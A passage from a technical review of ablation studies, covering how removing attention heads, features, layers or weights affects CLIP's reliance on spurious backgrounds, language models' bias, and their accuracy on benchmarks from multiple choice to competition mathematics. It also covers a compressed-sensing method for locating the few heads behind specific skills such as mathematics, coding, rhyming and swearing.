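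Each head's contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's representations of sentences, so the researchers could label heads with text. They started with 3,498 descriptions, most written by ChatGPT. For each head, their algorithm picked the description that accounted for the most variation in the head's output across images, subtracted that variation, and repeated the process on the remainder. One head's list included "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" and "Picture taken in Cyprus". Other heads had lists of colours, shapes or numbers of objects, and some had no clear theme.

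A person then read the lists and marked the heads that seemed to specialise in location. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct contributions of those heads and compared the result with the best of five trials that each ablated ten random heads.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | Small CLIP | Medium CLIP | Large CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Best of five random ablations | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
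| Location heads ablated | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

Targeted ablation produced a large gain of 25 points in the medium model, but ablating ten random heads produced a gain of 10 points there, and more than half of the targeted gain in the small model. The random results are the best of five attempts, so the typical random ablation did worse. Even so, part of the improvement from targeted ablation may have come from disturbing the model rather than from finding the right heads.

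The ablation was also fairly gentle, because it changed only what the heads added directly to the final representation. Later layers still received the heads' original output, so they could still use information about location and had no missing input to compensate for.

### More classes, more damage

A follow-up paper, *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025), repeated the ablation of location heads on Waterbirds and on a much harder task, CounterAnimal. Its images show 45 kinds of animal in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass, and CLIP must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

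| Average accuracy before and after ablating location heads (%) | Waterbirds, 2 classes | CounterAnimal, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP | 72.1 and 76.7 | 54.8 and 52.6 |
| Medium CLIP | 72.3 and 78.5 | 66.1 and 62.5 |
| Large CLIP | 69.5 and 71.5 | 72.7 and 71.4 |

In every model, removing the same kind of head helped on the two-class task but hurt on the 1,000-class task. This is surprising at first, since CounterAnimal also consists of images whose backgrounds should mislead a classifier.

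One likely reason is that a network could lose everything it knows about backgrounds without losing any average accuracy on Waterbirds. The background conflicts with the bird in exactly half of the 5,794 test images, so guessing the bird from the background would be right half the time. With 1,000 classes, even an unusual background can rule out many wrong answers. Grass is the wrong habitat for a polar bear, for example, but it still makes a fish or a sofa less likely. The location heads may also carry some information about the animals, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

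The replication also shows how much the results depend on who reads the labels. On Waterbirds, ablating location heads raised the medium model's worst-group accuracy to 61.8 per cent, compared with 72.9 in the original study. The intact models scored similarly (44.5 and 47.7), so most of the difference must have another cause. Yeo and colleagues pointed out that different people may classify the same list of descriptions differently.

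### Cutting an association instead of a concept

Yeo and colleagues proposed choosing heads by how much they contribute to CLIP's mistakes. They took images in which bird and background conflict, split them by whether CLIP classified them correctly, and compared how much each head contributed in the two groups. Heads that were more prominent in the wrong answers became candidates for removal, while those more prominent in the right answers became candidates for strengthening, by amplifying the part of their output that matched descriptions of the two kinds of bird. This selection relies on images with known backgrounds, though guessed labels also worked fairly well.

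Ablation alone raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7 to 62.5 per cent in the small model, from 44.5 to 51.8 in the medium one and from 50.3 to 60.5 in the large one. Average accuracy rose by about 3 points in each, so the ablation did no visible damage on this task. In the medium model, it removed only one head. Ablating some heads and strengthening the useful ones raised worst-group accuracy to between 71 and 75 per cent in all three models. Strengthening alone raised it to between 67 and 73 per cent, so it accounted for most of the combined gain.

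The choice of heads clearly mattered. When Yeo and colleagues applied both steps to random heads, worst-group accuracy fell below its intact level in all three models, with a low of 15.2 per cent in the medium one. Because they applied the two steps together, this result does not show how much damage random ablation does by itself.

They then investigated what the ablated heads had been doing. To find the heads that recognise backgrounds, they repeated the search with the task changed from naming the bird to naming the background, and found a different set. Ablating the background heads sharply reduced accuracy at naming backgrounds, while ablating the heads behind CLIP's mistakes reduced it much less.

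Yeo and colleagues also gave CLIP a harder task, in which it had to name both the bird and the background by choosing among sentences such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Ablating the heads behind its mistakes lowered performance only slightly. The researchers concluded that these heads link water with waterbirds and land with landbirds, and that other heads recognise the birds and the backgrounds.

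This result helps to explain why resemblance to the unwanted cue can be a poor guide to which heads to ablate. A head whose descriptions mention parks, streets and lakes resembles the cue, but recognising places is a fault only when the classifier uses the place to identify the bird. Most of the heads that people had marked as location heads seemed to recognise backgrounds, so ablating them would also remove that ability, and a test of bird classification alone would not detect the loss.

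Yeo and colleagues did not find this separation for gender. The heads behind gender bias in recognising occupations were the same heads that recognise gender, so ablating them to reduce the bias in CLIP may also reduce its ability to recognise gender. They suggested that background is easier to separate because it takes up more of the image.

### Correlation and causal effect as guides

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, selected features by correlation alone, zeroing those whose average activity on images with and without a cue differed by more than a threshold. They worked on one layer at a time and chose the threshold in two ways. In the strict version, they sought improvements in both overall and worst-group accuracy, while in the relaxed one they allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4 per cent.

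On Waterbirds, the best strict ablation raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent, and the best relaxed one raised it to 36.6. On photographs of celebrities, where blond hair was a misleading cue to gender, the strict ablation raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent, and the relaxed one raised it to 86.7. Much of the possible improvement required some loss of accuracy in other groups, as one would expect if features active on the cue are also useful for the task.

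Correlation worked better for reducing the influence of writing in images. CLIP may classify an object as a tiger if the word "tiger" is written across the photograph. Joseph and colleagues zeroed 495 features associated with writing, about 1 per cent of the total. On three sets of images with misleading words, accuracy rose from 66 to 72 per cent, from 63 to 67 per cent and from 54 to 79 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. Recognising an object seldom requires reading, so features for writing were good candidates for removal. The same ablation might greatly reduce accuracy on a task that involves reading signs or labels.

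Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared selection by correlation with selection by causal effect. They tested whether Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, could stop associating professions with a race or gender and still recognise which names are typical of which groups. They used lists of 400 names and 41 professions.

Shan and Mueller chose features in two ways. They first took the 100 features in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the probability of the model's answer, and then the 100 whose activity correlated most strongly with a group label. They also tried the features that appeared in both sets.

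The measure of bias was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(c) log(P(c)/R(c)), which grows as the model's distribution of answers P moves away from a reference distribution R. For race and gender, the reference gave every group an equal share, so a model that answered at random would appear unbiased. The test on names guards against ablations that score well by destroying the model's knowledge of the groups.

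| Task and selection | Change in bias | Change in name accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, by causal effect on name answers | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, by causal effect on name answers | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race, by correlation in the profession task | Little improvement | −14.5% |
| Race, features chosen by both methods | Up to +95% or more | Little change |

Selecting features by causal effect worked better here, though it reduced gender bias only slightly. If a model labelled 90 per cent of people in some profession as men, a 6.1 per cent fall in this measure would correspond to a drop to about 89 per cent. Racial bias fell more overall, but it rose for janitors and carpenters while falling for engineers, developers and sheriffs, so the ablation partly shifted bias from some professions to others. A stricter filter did not make the ablation safer, since removing only the features that both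 methods had chosen could nearly double racial bias.

The best ablations left name recognition almost intact, which is odd because they used features chosen for their effect on name answers. Shan and Mueller found that many of these features respond to formal or technical language rather than to race or gender, and concluded that stereotypes and recognition use separate mechanisms. Two other explanations are possible. The intact model matched names with gender 87 per cent of the time and with race 95 per cent, so it may have had enough margin to absorb some damage. Shan and Mueller also ablated the features only at the last word fragment of each name or profession, so the information may have reached the answer from elsewhere in the prompt. In either case, recognition would be more redundant than it seems, and stereotypes might be too.

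The ranking of the two selection methods reversed when the model had to say what level of education each profession needs, with the actual distribution in US labour statistics as the reference. Selection by correlation reduced bias by about 31 per cent, while selection by causal effect increased it by 75.5 per cent. After the causal ablation, the model answered "bachelor's degree" for every teacher and moved counsellors from mostly master's to mostly bachelor's degrees. Shan and Mueller called this prior collapse, meaning that the model fell back on a common answer and ignored the profession.

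The reversal makes sense because the two methods select different components. A causal score is high for any component that supports the model's answer. If the whole answer is unwanted, as when a model infers race from a job title, those components should be removed. But an answer about education combines real knowledge of professions with some bias, and a causal score does not distinguish them. Correlation selects components that represent the attribute, and removing them is safe only if the ability being kept does not depend on that attribute. Recognising names does depend on race, and accuracy on names fell by 14.5 per cent.

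### Cues that spread through the network

All these methods assume that the components that resemble the cue still contain it during ablation. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) tested a version of this assumption. They trained two standard image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with misleading scenes and objects. Then they made a copy of each image without the cue and recorded each network's activity on both versions.

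One layer at a time, they replaced the network's activity at the cue's position in the original image with the activity from the copy. This is a kind of resample ablation that uses a matched image instead of a random one. They then measured how much of the cue's effect the replacement undid. In a hypothetical case, if a water background raises the score for "waterbird" from 2 to 6 and the replacement lowers it to 3, the replacement has undone three quarters of the effect.

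Replacing activity at the cue's original position worked well in early layers, but in 86 to 93 per cent of cases it had little effect on the answer beyond a certain depth. The median depth was between 57 and 66 per cent of the way through the network. The cue had usually begun to spread before that point, and differences between the two versions of the image appeared at other positions too.

Wang and Lu describe this as classifiers using cues after their removal, which can be misleading because the cue was still in the image and earlier layers had already copied its information elsewhere. Some of the effect is also unavoidable in vision transformers that take their answer from a separate position that doesn't represent any part of the image. By the last layer, replacing activity at the cue's position cannot change such a network's answer. The informative findings are therefore how early the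 replacement stops affecting the answer and that this point varies from image to image.

The timing fits the results of other ablations. Joseph and colleagues had their best results on Waterbirds in layers 2 and 5 of a network with layers numbered 0 to 11. In the biography classifier, most of the effect came from features at the embedding layer. Gandelsman and colleagues succeeded in the last four layers, but they removed the heads' contributions to the final representation from every part of the image. A cue may be easiest to remove either before it spreads or when the network gathers it to produce an answer.

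Wang and Lu also compared ways of removing the cue. Removing it from the image raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8 to 85.7 per cent, but lowered accuracy from 98.1 to 93.0 per cent on images where the background agreed with the bird. Some loss on those images is expected, because the background had been helping the classifier. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7 to 63.8 per cent, and accuracy on images where the cue agreed with the class fell from 98.3 to 90.7 per cent.

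They did better with a small added network that chose a layer for each image and replaced the activity there with an estimate of what it would have been without the cue. Accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.8 per cent in the worst group and 97.2 per cent on the agreeing images. On UrbanCars it was 77.3 and 96.5 per cent. Choosing the layer separately for each image beat the best fixed layer by 2.4 and 3.4 points in the worst group. Much of the damage from removing the cue at the input was evidently avoidable. But the added network was trained on the correct labels and needed a map of where the cue was, so its low collateral damage does not carry over to ablation that simply switches components off.

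## How many components a language model can lose on easy and hard benchmarks

Some researchers remove many components that seem to do little, usually to make a model smaller or faster, whereas cue removal targets components that seem to carry something unwanted. They often test the reduced model on several benchmarks, which can show whether performance drops first on hard tasks. But benchmarks also differ in answer format, chance level and output length, any of which can make a task look fragile.

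### Spare attention heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed attention heads in an English–French translation model and in a BERT language model fine-tuned for classification, without retraining either. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. When they removed heads one at a time from the part of the translation model that reads the source sentence, only 8 of the 96 removals significantly changed the score, and 4 of those 8 improved it.

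Removing many heads together did more harm than this suggests. Michel and colleagues used a gradient to estimate each head's importance, then removed heads in steps of 10 per cent, starting with the least important. The translation model could lose about 20 per cent of its heads before quality dropped noticeably. BERT could lose about 40 per cent when judging whether one sentence follows from another, 50 per cent when judging grammar or recognising paraphrases, and 60 per cent when classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

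That order roughly matches most people's idea of difficulty, but the translation model also depends on a kind of head that BERT lacks, which carries information from the source sentence to the translation. Removing more than 60 per cent of these heads ruined the output, but the model still scored around 30 BLEU, down from 36, when it kept only 20 per cent of either of the other two kinds.

The gap between the effects of removing heads one at a time and removing them together could mean that small losses add up, or that some heads can compensate when others are removed. Importance scores from the intact network miss spare components, which matter only after others are gone, so bulk removal may take them out first. If so, a model that performs well after losing half its heads could be much more sensitive to further removals.

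Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, compared two English–Russian translation tasks. They attached an adjustable gate to every head, added a penalty for each open gate and continued training, so the model could adapt as it lost heads. On film subtitles, the model lost only 0.25 BLEU when it kept 4 of the 48 heads that read the source sentence. On WMT, a standard collection of more complex text, it needed 10 heads to stay within 0.15 BLEU of its original score.

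The contrast also appeared when pruning could remove any of the model's 144 heads. The subtitle model lost 0.13 BLEU with 28 heads left, and the WMT model lost 0.70 with 26 left. WMT sentences were three times as long on average, which may explain part of the difference. The WMT model had also trained on 2.5 million sentence pairs and the subtitle model on 6 million, so text difficulty was not all that varied. During the extra training, some surviving heads took over the functions of removed ones. These figures therefore show how many heads are enough after the model adapts, which is a more forgiving test than removing heads from a finished network without retraining.

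In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) removed components without retraining from a far larger model, OPT-66B, which has 4,608 attention heads. They tested it on 14 tasks covering science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and inference, none of which required a worked solution. They ranked the heads by importance separately for each task, then zeroed them 10 per cent at a time, starting with the least important. Average accuracy changed little until about 70 per cent of the heads had been removed. The model could lose only about 20 per cent of its MLP blocks without a large drop in accuracy, or 10 per cent when the prompt contained worked examples.

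Some tasks gave odd results that don't show in the average. On two of them, accuracy without worked examples rose after 70 per cent of the heads were removed. On another, MultiRC, the intact model already did poorly, and a model that has barely learned a task will seem to tolerate the loss of almost any heads because its accuracy has little room to fall.

The 70 per cent figure also depends on choosing heads for the task being tested. Bansal and colleagues pruned heads using the ranking from ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, and tested the model on two common-sense tasks. Accuracy barely changed with 50 per cent of heads removed but fell sharply by 70 per cent. An ability that researchers did not consider when choosing the heads can therefore fail before 70 per cent are removed.

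### Mathematics falls to zero and multiple choice falls to chance

None of those 14 tasks tests multi-step mathematics. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) includes GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that require a written solution. The paper studies two small hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with a method of moving information along the text that takes less computation. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, that method is linear attention, used in 18 layers, while 6 other layers use ordinary attention. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, it is Mamba-2, which runs in parallel with ordinary attention in each of the 36 blocks.

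Each group ablation removed every component of one type. For Qwen this meant skipping whole layers, including their MLP blocks, while for Falcon it meant zeroing one path and leaving the rest of the block in place. The other four benchmarks were multiple choice: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (everyday situations) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
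|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 2,000 | 299 | 2,000 | 790 | 100 |
| Qwen, intact | 48.9 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 28.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen without linear attention | 25.0 | 26.1 | 26.8 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen without ordinary attention | 21.4 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 |
| Falcon, intact | 56.8 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 22.3 | 40.0 |
| Falcon without Mamba-2 | 22.4 | 21.1 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 3.0 |
| Falcon without attention | 22.8 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 22.7 | 0.0 |

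Borobia and colleagues called mathematics the most fragile ability and TruthfulQA the most robust. Much of that contrast arises because guessing earns different scores on different benchmarks, about 25 per cent on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag but almost zero on GSM8K. All four ablations reduced MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores to about chance, so the models lost those abilities as completely as they lost mathematics. ARC-Challenge scores fell by more percentage points than GSM8K scores in all four ablations. TruthfulQA questions typically have four or five options, so both models scored close to chance before the ablation and their scores had little room to fall.

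Removing a whole type of component damaged these models too much to show which task fails first. Borobia and colleagues also removed Falcon's components from one third of its depth at a time, and the model still worked when the removed components came from the middle or late third. The next table shows the share of above-chance accuracy lost, calculated from their scores.

| Removed from Falcon | MMLU (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | HellaSwag (%) | GSM8K (%) |
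|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, middle third | 36 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Attention, middle third | 40 | 37 | 38 | 100 |
| Mamba-2, late third | 9 | 12 | 10 | 60 |
| Attention, late third | 5 | 16 | 8 | 35 |

Scores fell far more on GSM8K than on the other tests in three of the four cases, and chance levels cannot explain the difference. These ablations were tested on only 50 GSM8K questions, so the 35 per cent loss in the last row could plausibly be luck, but the 60 and 100 per cent losses are too large to be.

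As a control, Borobia and colleagues removed 18 randomly chosen layers from Qwen instead of the 18 linear ones. Mean accuracy over the five benchmarks was 19.9 per cent without the random layers and 20.2 per cent without the linear ones. This comparison is uninformative, because a model that scores at chance on four tests and zero on the fifth averages about 20 per cent whichever layers it has lost.

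Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, can still differ between such damaged models. Removing the 6 attention layers raised it from 7.6 to 625, while removing 6 random layers raised it to an average of 41,154. Almost all of that average comes from one of the five random draws, which happened to include the first layer. The other four averaged 350, so removing the indispensable first layer mattered more than the number of layers removed.

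### How the choice of layers changes the result

Most researchers who remove whole layers choose them more carefully. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) looked for a block of consecutive layers whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as its input. They removed the block, joined the layers on either side and repaired the join with a little further training. Accuracy on MMLU stayed roughly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came after they had removed 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in Llama-2 models, about 35 per cent in Mistral-7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen models of the time.

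Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag began to fall as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggested that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts.

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) showed that this result depends partly on how researchers choose the layers. A layer can make a small change that later layers amplify, so a close match between its input and output does not make it safe to remove. In the language model OLMo, layer 16 seems unimportant by this measure, yet removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66 per cent across ten datasets. The correlation between similarity and the actual effect on accuracy was weak to moderate (0.15 in OLMo, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.46 in Pythia).

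Their alternative removes each layer in turn, measures the share of above-chance accuracy lost, deletes the layer whose removal loses the least, and repeats. They applied both methods to Llama-3-8B. When they chose layers by similarity, accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K declined early, as Gromov and colleagues had found. When they chose by measured accuracy, the model still scored over 75 per cent on HellaSwag after losing 22 per cent of its layers, compared with 79 per cent intact. The method helped less on GSM8K, where removing two layers did little damage. The early decline on HellaSwag therefore came largely from removing the wrong layers, while on mathematics the model could lose fewer layers even when they were better chosen.

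The choice of which layers to remove matters less if the model is retrained afterward, at least for small cuts. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and retrained the model, even random selection was competitive. When they removed half, the retrained models scored 42 with layers chosen by measured accuracy, 31 with layers chosen by similarity and 21 with layers chosen at random, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

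### Easy and hard questions in the same format

The same experiments include a cleaner test of difficulty, using ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Both contain multiple-choice questions on school science, but the Challenge questions are those that simple methods get wrong. Intact Llama-3-8B scored 81.0 per cent on ARC-Easy and 53.2 per cent on ARC-Challenge. Hinostroza and colleagues used eight pruning methods to reduce the model by a quarter and tested each reduced model on both sets. The table shows results for four of the methods, with chance taken as 25 per cent.

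| How the cut was chosen | Points lost, Easy | Points lost, Challenge | Share above chance lost, Easy (%) | Share above chance lost, Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 9.3 | 5.8 | 17 | 21 |
| Similarity of input and output | 14.1 | 9.6 | 25 | 34 |
| Narrowing layers instead of removing them | 10.7 | 12.0 | 19 | 43 |
| Perplexity | 32.1 | 21.3 | 57 | 76 |

The model lost a larger share of its above-chance accuracy on the Challenge questions under all eight methods, but it lost more percentage points on the Easy questions under seven of them, so which set looks more fragile depends on the measure. A cut that reduces the model's decision margins equally on both sets could produce this pattern, so the pattern does not show that hard science questions use more layers. The method of choosing the cut made a larger difference than the difficulty of the questions, with the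 share lost on ARC-Easy ranging from 17 to 57 per cent depending on the method.

### Written answers and lost skills

Many of the reasoning benchmarks with the largest drops require a written solution, and a damaged model has more chances to go wrong over hundreds of words than in a choice between four options. Gromov and colleagues tested whether length explains the drops by having the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy still stayed flat as they removed layers, whereas accuracy on HellaSwag, which needs no writing, fell immediately. They took this as initial evidence that reasoning matters more than length.

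This evidence is weak. The intact model's MMLU score fell from about 69 to about 43 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning, so the questions evidently did not require written reasoning, and the lower score left the model less accuracy to lose. The HellaSwag half of the argument also depends on a method that later turned out to remove the wrong layers.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained each one on responses that the intact model had written. Llama-3.1-8B then kept nearly 90 per cent of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4 per cent on tests that required written output.

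Guessing again explains some of that gap, because it scores 50 per cent on two of their seven multiple-choice tests and about 25 per cent on the others. The percentages are not corrected for guessing, so they understate the loss on those tests.

Even so, the models' mathematical ability was hard to restore. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K-style problems, which should have helped recovery. Llama rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent for the intact model. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 65.2 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent when intact, and Mistral-7B reached only 11.3 per cent, compared with 46.1 per cent.

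Two further experiments suggest that having to write out an answer does not fully explain this. Removing some single layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and programming problems, while scores for summarising news articles mostly held steady. Summaries are also written out, but they have no single right answer, and one mistake need not ruin the rest.

In the other experiment, the models answered sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 with a single digit, so they didn't need to write out a solution. Average accuracy was 72.5 per cent in the intact models, 29 per cent after the loss of a quarter of the layers, and 51.1 per cent after retraining. The models had lost some ability to calculate, which also showed in their longer solutions. One reduced model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens, but then miscalculated 32 × 6 as 364.

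Single-digit sums are easy for people, so a problem's overall difficulty only partly predicts whether a model will fail it after ablation. The model may fail because the problem requires one fragile skill. If the problem requires that skill many times, small losses at each step can also compound.

### Competition mathematics and reasoning that never ends

Comparing easier and harder mathematics avoids the problems of chance level and format, since both require a written answer that is almost impossible to guess. Recent experiments have made this comparison with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. These experiments involve pruning individual weights, so the percentages removed are not comparable with percentages of heads or layers.

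*Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) tested one pruned model on three benchmarks of increasing difficulty. The model lost 1.9 points of accuracy on GSM8K, 3.1 on the harder MATH-500, and 14.0 on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Pruning also doubled the average length of its reasoning on GSM8K, from 386 to 799 tokens (words or word fragments), with little effect on accuracy. On AIME, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose by 13.1 points, nearly as much as accuracy fell.

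Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues examined in *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) whether pruned models had lost the ability to reason or only the ability to finish. They pruned 50 or 60 per cent of the weights in several reasoning models and tested them on the two hardest of MATH-500's five levels and on the 2025 AIME. A response counted as correct only if the model committed to a final answer within 16,384 tokens. Dividing accuracy by the share of responses that finished gives the accuracy among finished responses.

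| Unpruned, 50% pruned and 60% pruned | Accuracy (%) | Responses finished (%) | Accuracy among finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, MATH-500 | 88, 82, 68 | 99, 95, 80 | 89, 86, 84 |
| Qwen-14B, AIME | 54, 36, 27 | 88, 63, 39 | 62, 57, 68 |
| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 82, 66, 30 | 98, 89, 51 | 84, 74, 59 |
| Llama-8B, AIME | 34, 22, 3 | 70, 75, 29 | 49, 29, 11 |

Qwen-14B's finished answers were about as accurate after pruning as before, even on AIME, so most of its drop in accuracy was on answers it didn't finish. Llama-8B's finished answers became much less accurate, especially on AIME. But the finished answers may come mostly from easier problems, which would make both models look better than they are.

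Nguyen and colleagues found that many unfinished responses had already reached the right answer. In Qwen-14B at 60 per cent pruning, 39 per cent of unfinished responses on MATH-500 had done so, usually within the first eighth of the text. The model then kept rechecking its work or repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Quadrupling the token limit barely improved accuracy. If all of these responses had stopped at the right answer, Qwen-14B would have regained only about 8 of the 21 points it lost on MATH-500.

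The Qwen models could still identify a stopping point after moderate pruning. Given a correct solution from the intact model, models pruned by 60 per cent assigned a probability of at least 0.85 to stopping in the right place. At 70 per cent pruning, that probability fell to 0.13 or less. Adding a direction to the residual stream that pushed the model towards finishing raised pruned Qwen-14B's average over mathematics and programming from 44.0 to 47.1 per cent, but did not improve its AIME score. The intact model averaged 71.9 per cent.

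Some of the loss may also depend on which weights are removed. Many pruning methods use a sample of text to find the weights whose removal changes each layer's output least. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) tried ordinary web pages, problems without solutions, and problems with the model's own reasoning, on the view that the sample should resemble what the model will later write. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model with half its weights removed scored 24.2 per cent on AIME when the sample was its own reasoning and 19.2 per cent when it was web text. The two tests also used different pruning algorithms, and AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is at most weak evidence that the sample matters.

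A simple calculation can test whether competition problems depend on more of the network than easier ones. It assumes that a model solves a problem whenever its ability exceeds the problem's difficulty, and that difficulties within each test follow a normal distribution. Each accuracy then gives the distance between the model's ability and the average difficulty, in standard deviations. With 60 per cent of the weights removed, each model's ability fell by similar amounts on the two tests. Qwen-14B's fell by 0.74 standard deviations on MATH-500 and 0.73 on AIME, and Llama-8B's fell by 1.46 and 1.43.

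By this measure, pruning did the same damage to both levels of mathematics, although Llama-8B lost 64 per cent of its accuracy on MATH-500 and 90 per cent on AIME. At 50 per cent pruning, the damage was greater on AIME than on MATH-500 in Qwen-14B (0.47 against 0.26) but smaller in Llama-8B (0.38 against 0.53). AIME has so few problems that these differences may be noise. Yin and colleagues' results from varying the difficulty of a single task can be read the same way.

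Harder problems can fail first even if they don't rely on more components, because the model was already closer to its limit on them. Problems that the intact model only just solves are therefore the most sensitive test of collateral damage.

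## Knocking out the few attention heads behind one skill

Targeted ablation can remove a skill with little collateral damage only if the parts that the skill most depends on contribute little to other skills. Bair, Xu and colleagues tested this for mathematics, coding, rhyming and swearing in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, the source of the five mathematics heads mentioned earlier. In six language models, removing five attention heads often cut the score on one skill by at least half, while the average of four general benchmarks never fell by more than 3.7 points.

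### Searching with random groups of heads

The simplest search ablates each head in turn, removes the one whose ablation hurts performance most, and repeats. This greedy search takes 5,120 model evaluations to find five heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. Bair and colleagues usually needed only 100 or 200. They ablated a random group of heads, scored the model on about 100 questions, repeated this with other groups, and estimated each head's effect from the scores.

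Suppose a model with four heads, A through D, scores 80. It scores 41 without A and B, 40 without A and C, 79 without B and D, and 80 without C and D. Although nobody ablated A alone, the simplest explanation is that removing it lowers the score by about 40 points, while removing any other head barely changes the score.

With 1,024 heads and 100 scores, many different sets of effects would fit the data. The researchers therefore used Lasso, a form of regression that prefers solutions in which most effects are zero. It finds the effects x that minimise

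(1/2M) ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ‖x‖₁

M is the number of evaluations and y is the list of M scores. Φ is a table with one row per evaluation and one column per head, with 1 where the head was ablated and 0 elsewhere. β₀ is the estimated score with no heads ablated. The first term measures how badly the estimated effects predict the scores. The second term is the sum of the effects' absolute values multiplied by λ, set to 0.01, and it pushes small effects to zero. The five heads with the most negative effects become the targets.

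The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much to any one skill. If k heads out of N matter, the number of evaluations needed grows roughly with k log(N/k), which is much smaller than N. The method also assumes additivity, meaning that removing several heads together lowers performance by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. The regression treats any departure from that sum as noise.

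A hundred evaluations provide little data on each head. In the search for mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B, each evaluation ablated 2 per cent of the heads, or about 20, so each head was ablated in only about two of the 100 evaluations. Any given pair had about a 4 per cent chance of being ablated together at least once, so the search would rarely detect heads that can replace each other. With 100 evaluations, the search found on average half of the top two heads from a complete one-at-a-time search, and with 200 or 300 it found two thirds. Increasing the number of evaluations from 100 to 300 raised the loss on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 40.6 to 52.4 points.

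*ProxySPEX* (2025) tested whether the effects of attention heads add up by fitting a model that includes interactions between heads. It used Llama 3.1 8B and a set of history questions, and chose which heads to keep within three layers at a time. The pruned networks were consistently more accurate than those pruned using Lasso. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, also accounted for a much larger share of the estimated effects in deep layers than in early ones.

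Bair and colleagues replied that they need only the few most damaging heads, which an additive model can identify. Removing the heads they found with 300 evaluations lowered the GSM8K score by 41.1 points, while removing those ProxySPEX found with 500 lowered it by 41.9. But they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its usual number of evaluations and confined it to three layers that contain the two most important mathematics heads. The comparison suggests that an additive model is good enough for finding dominant heads, but it is weak evidence about skills that have none.

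### Results for six models and four skills

The table gives each model's score before and after removing five heads, averaged over three runs of the search. Coding scores come from MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Swearing is the number of swear words a model produces, as a percentage of the intact model's count.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Rhyming | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
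| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 to 10.1 | 32.2 to 25.3 | 41.6 to 8.9 | 100 to 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 to 24.8 | 46.2 to 35.8 | 67.3 to 47.2 | 100 to 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 to 37.8 | 58.4 to 46.7 | 65.5 to 47.2 | 100 to 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 to 31.9 | 53.6 to 4.6 | 29.2 to 11.8 | 100 to 78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 to 22.1 | 37.6 to 2.7 | 38.9 to 11.2 | 100 to 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 to 22.5 | 36.0 to 0.0 | 56.6 to 26.5 | 100 to 67 |

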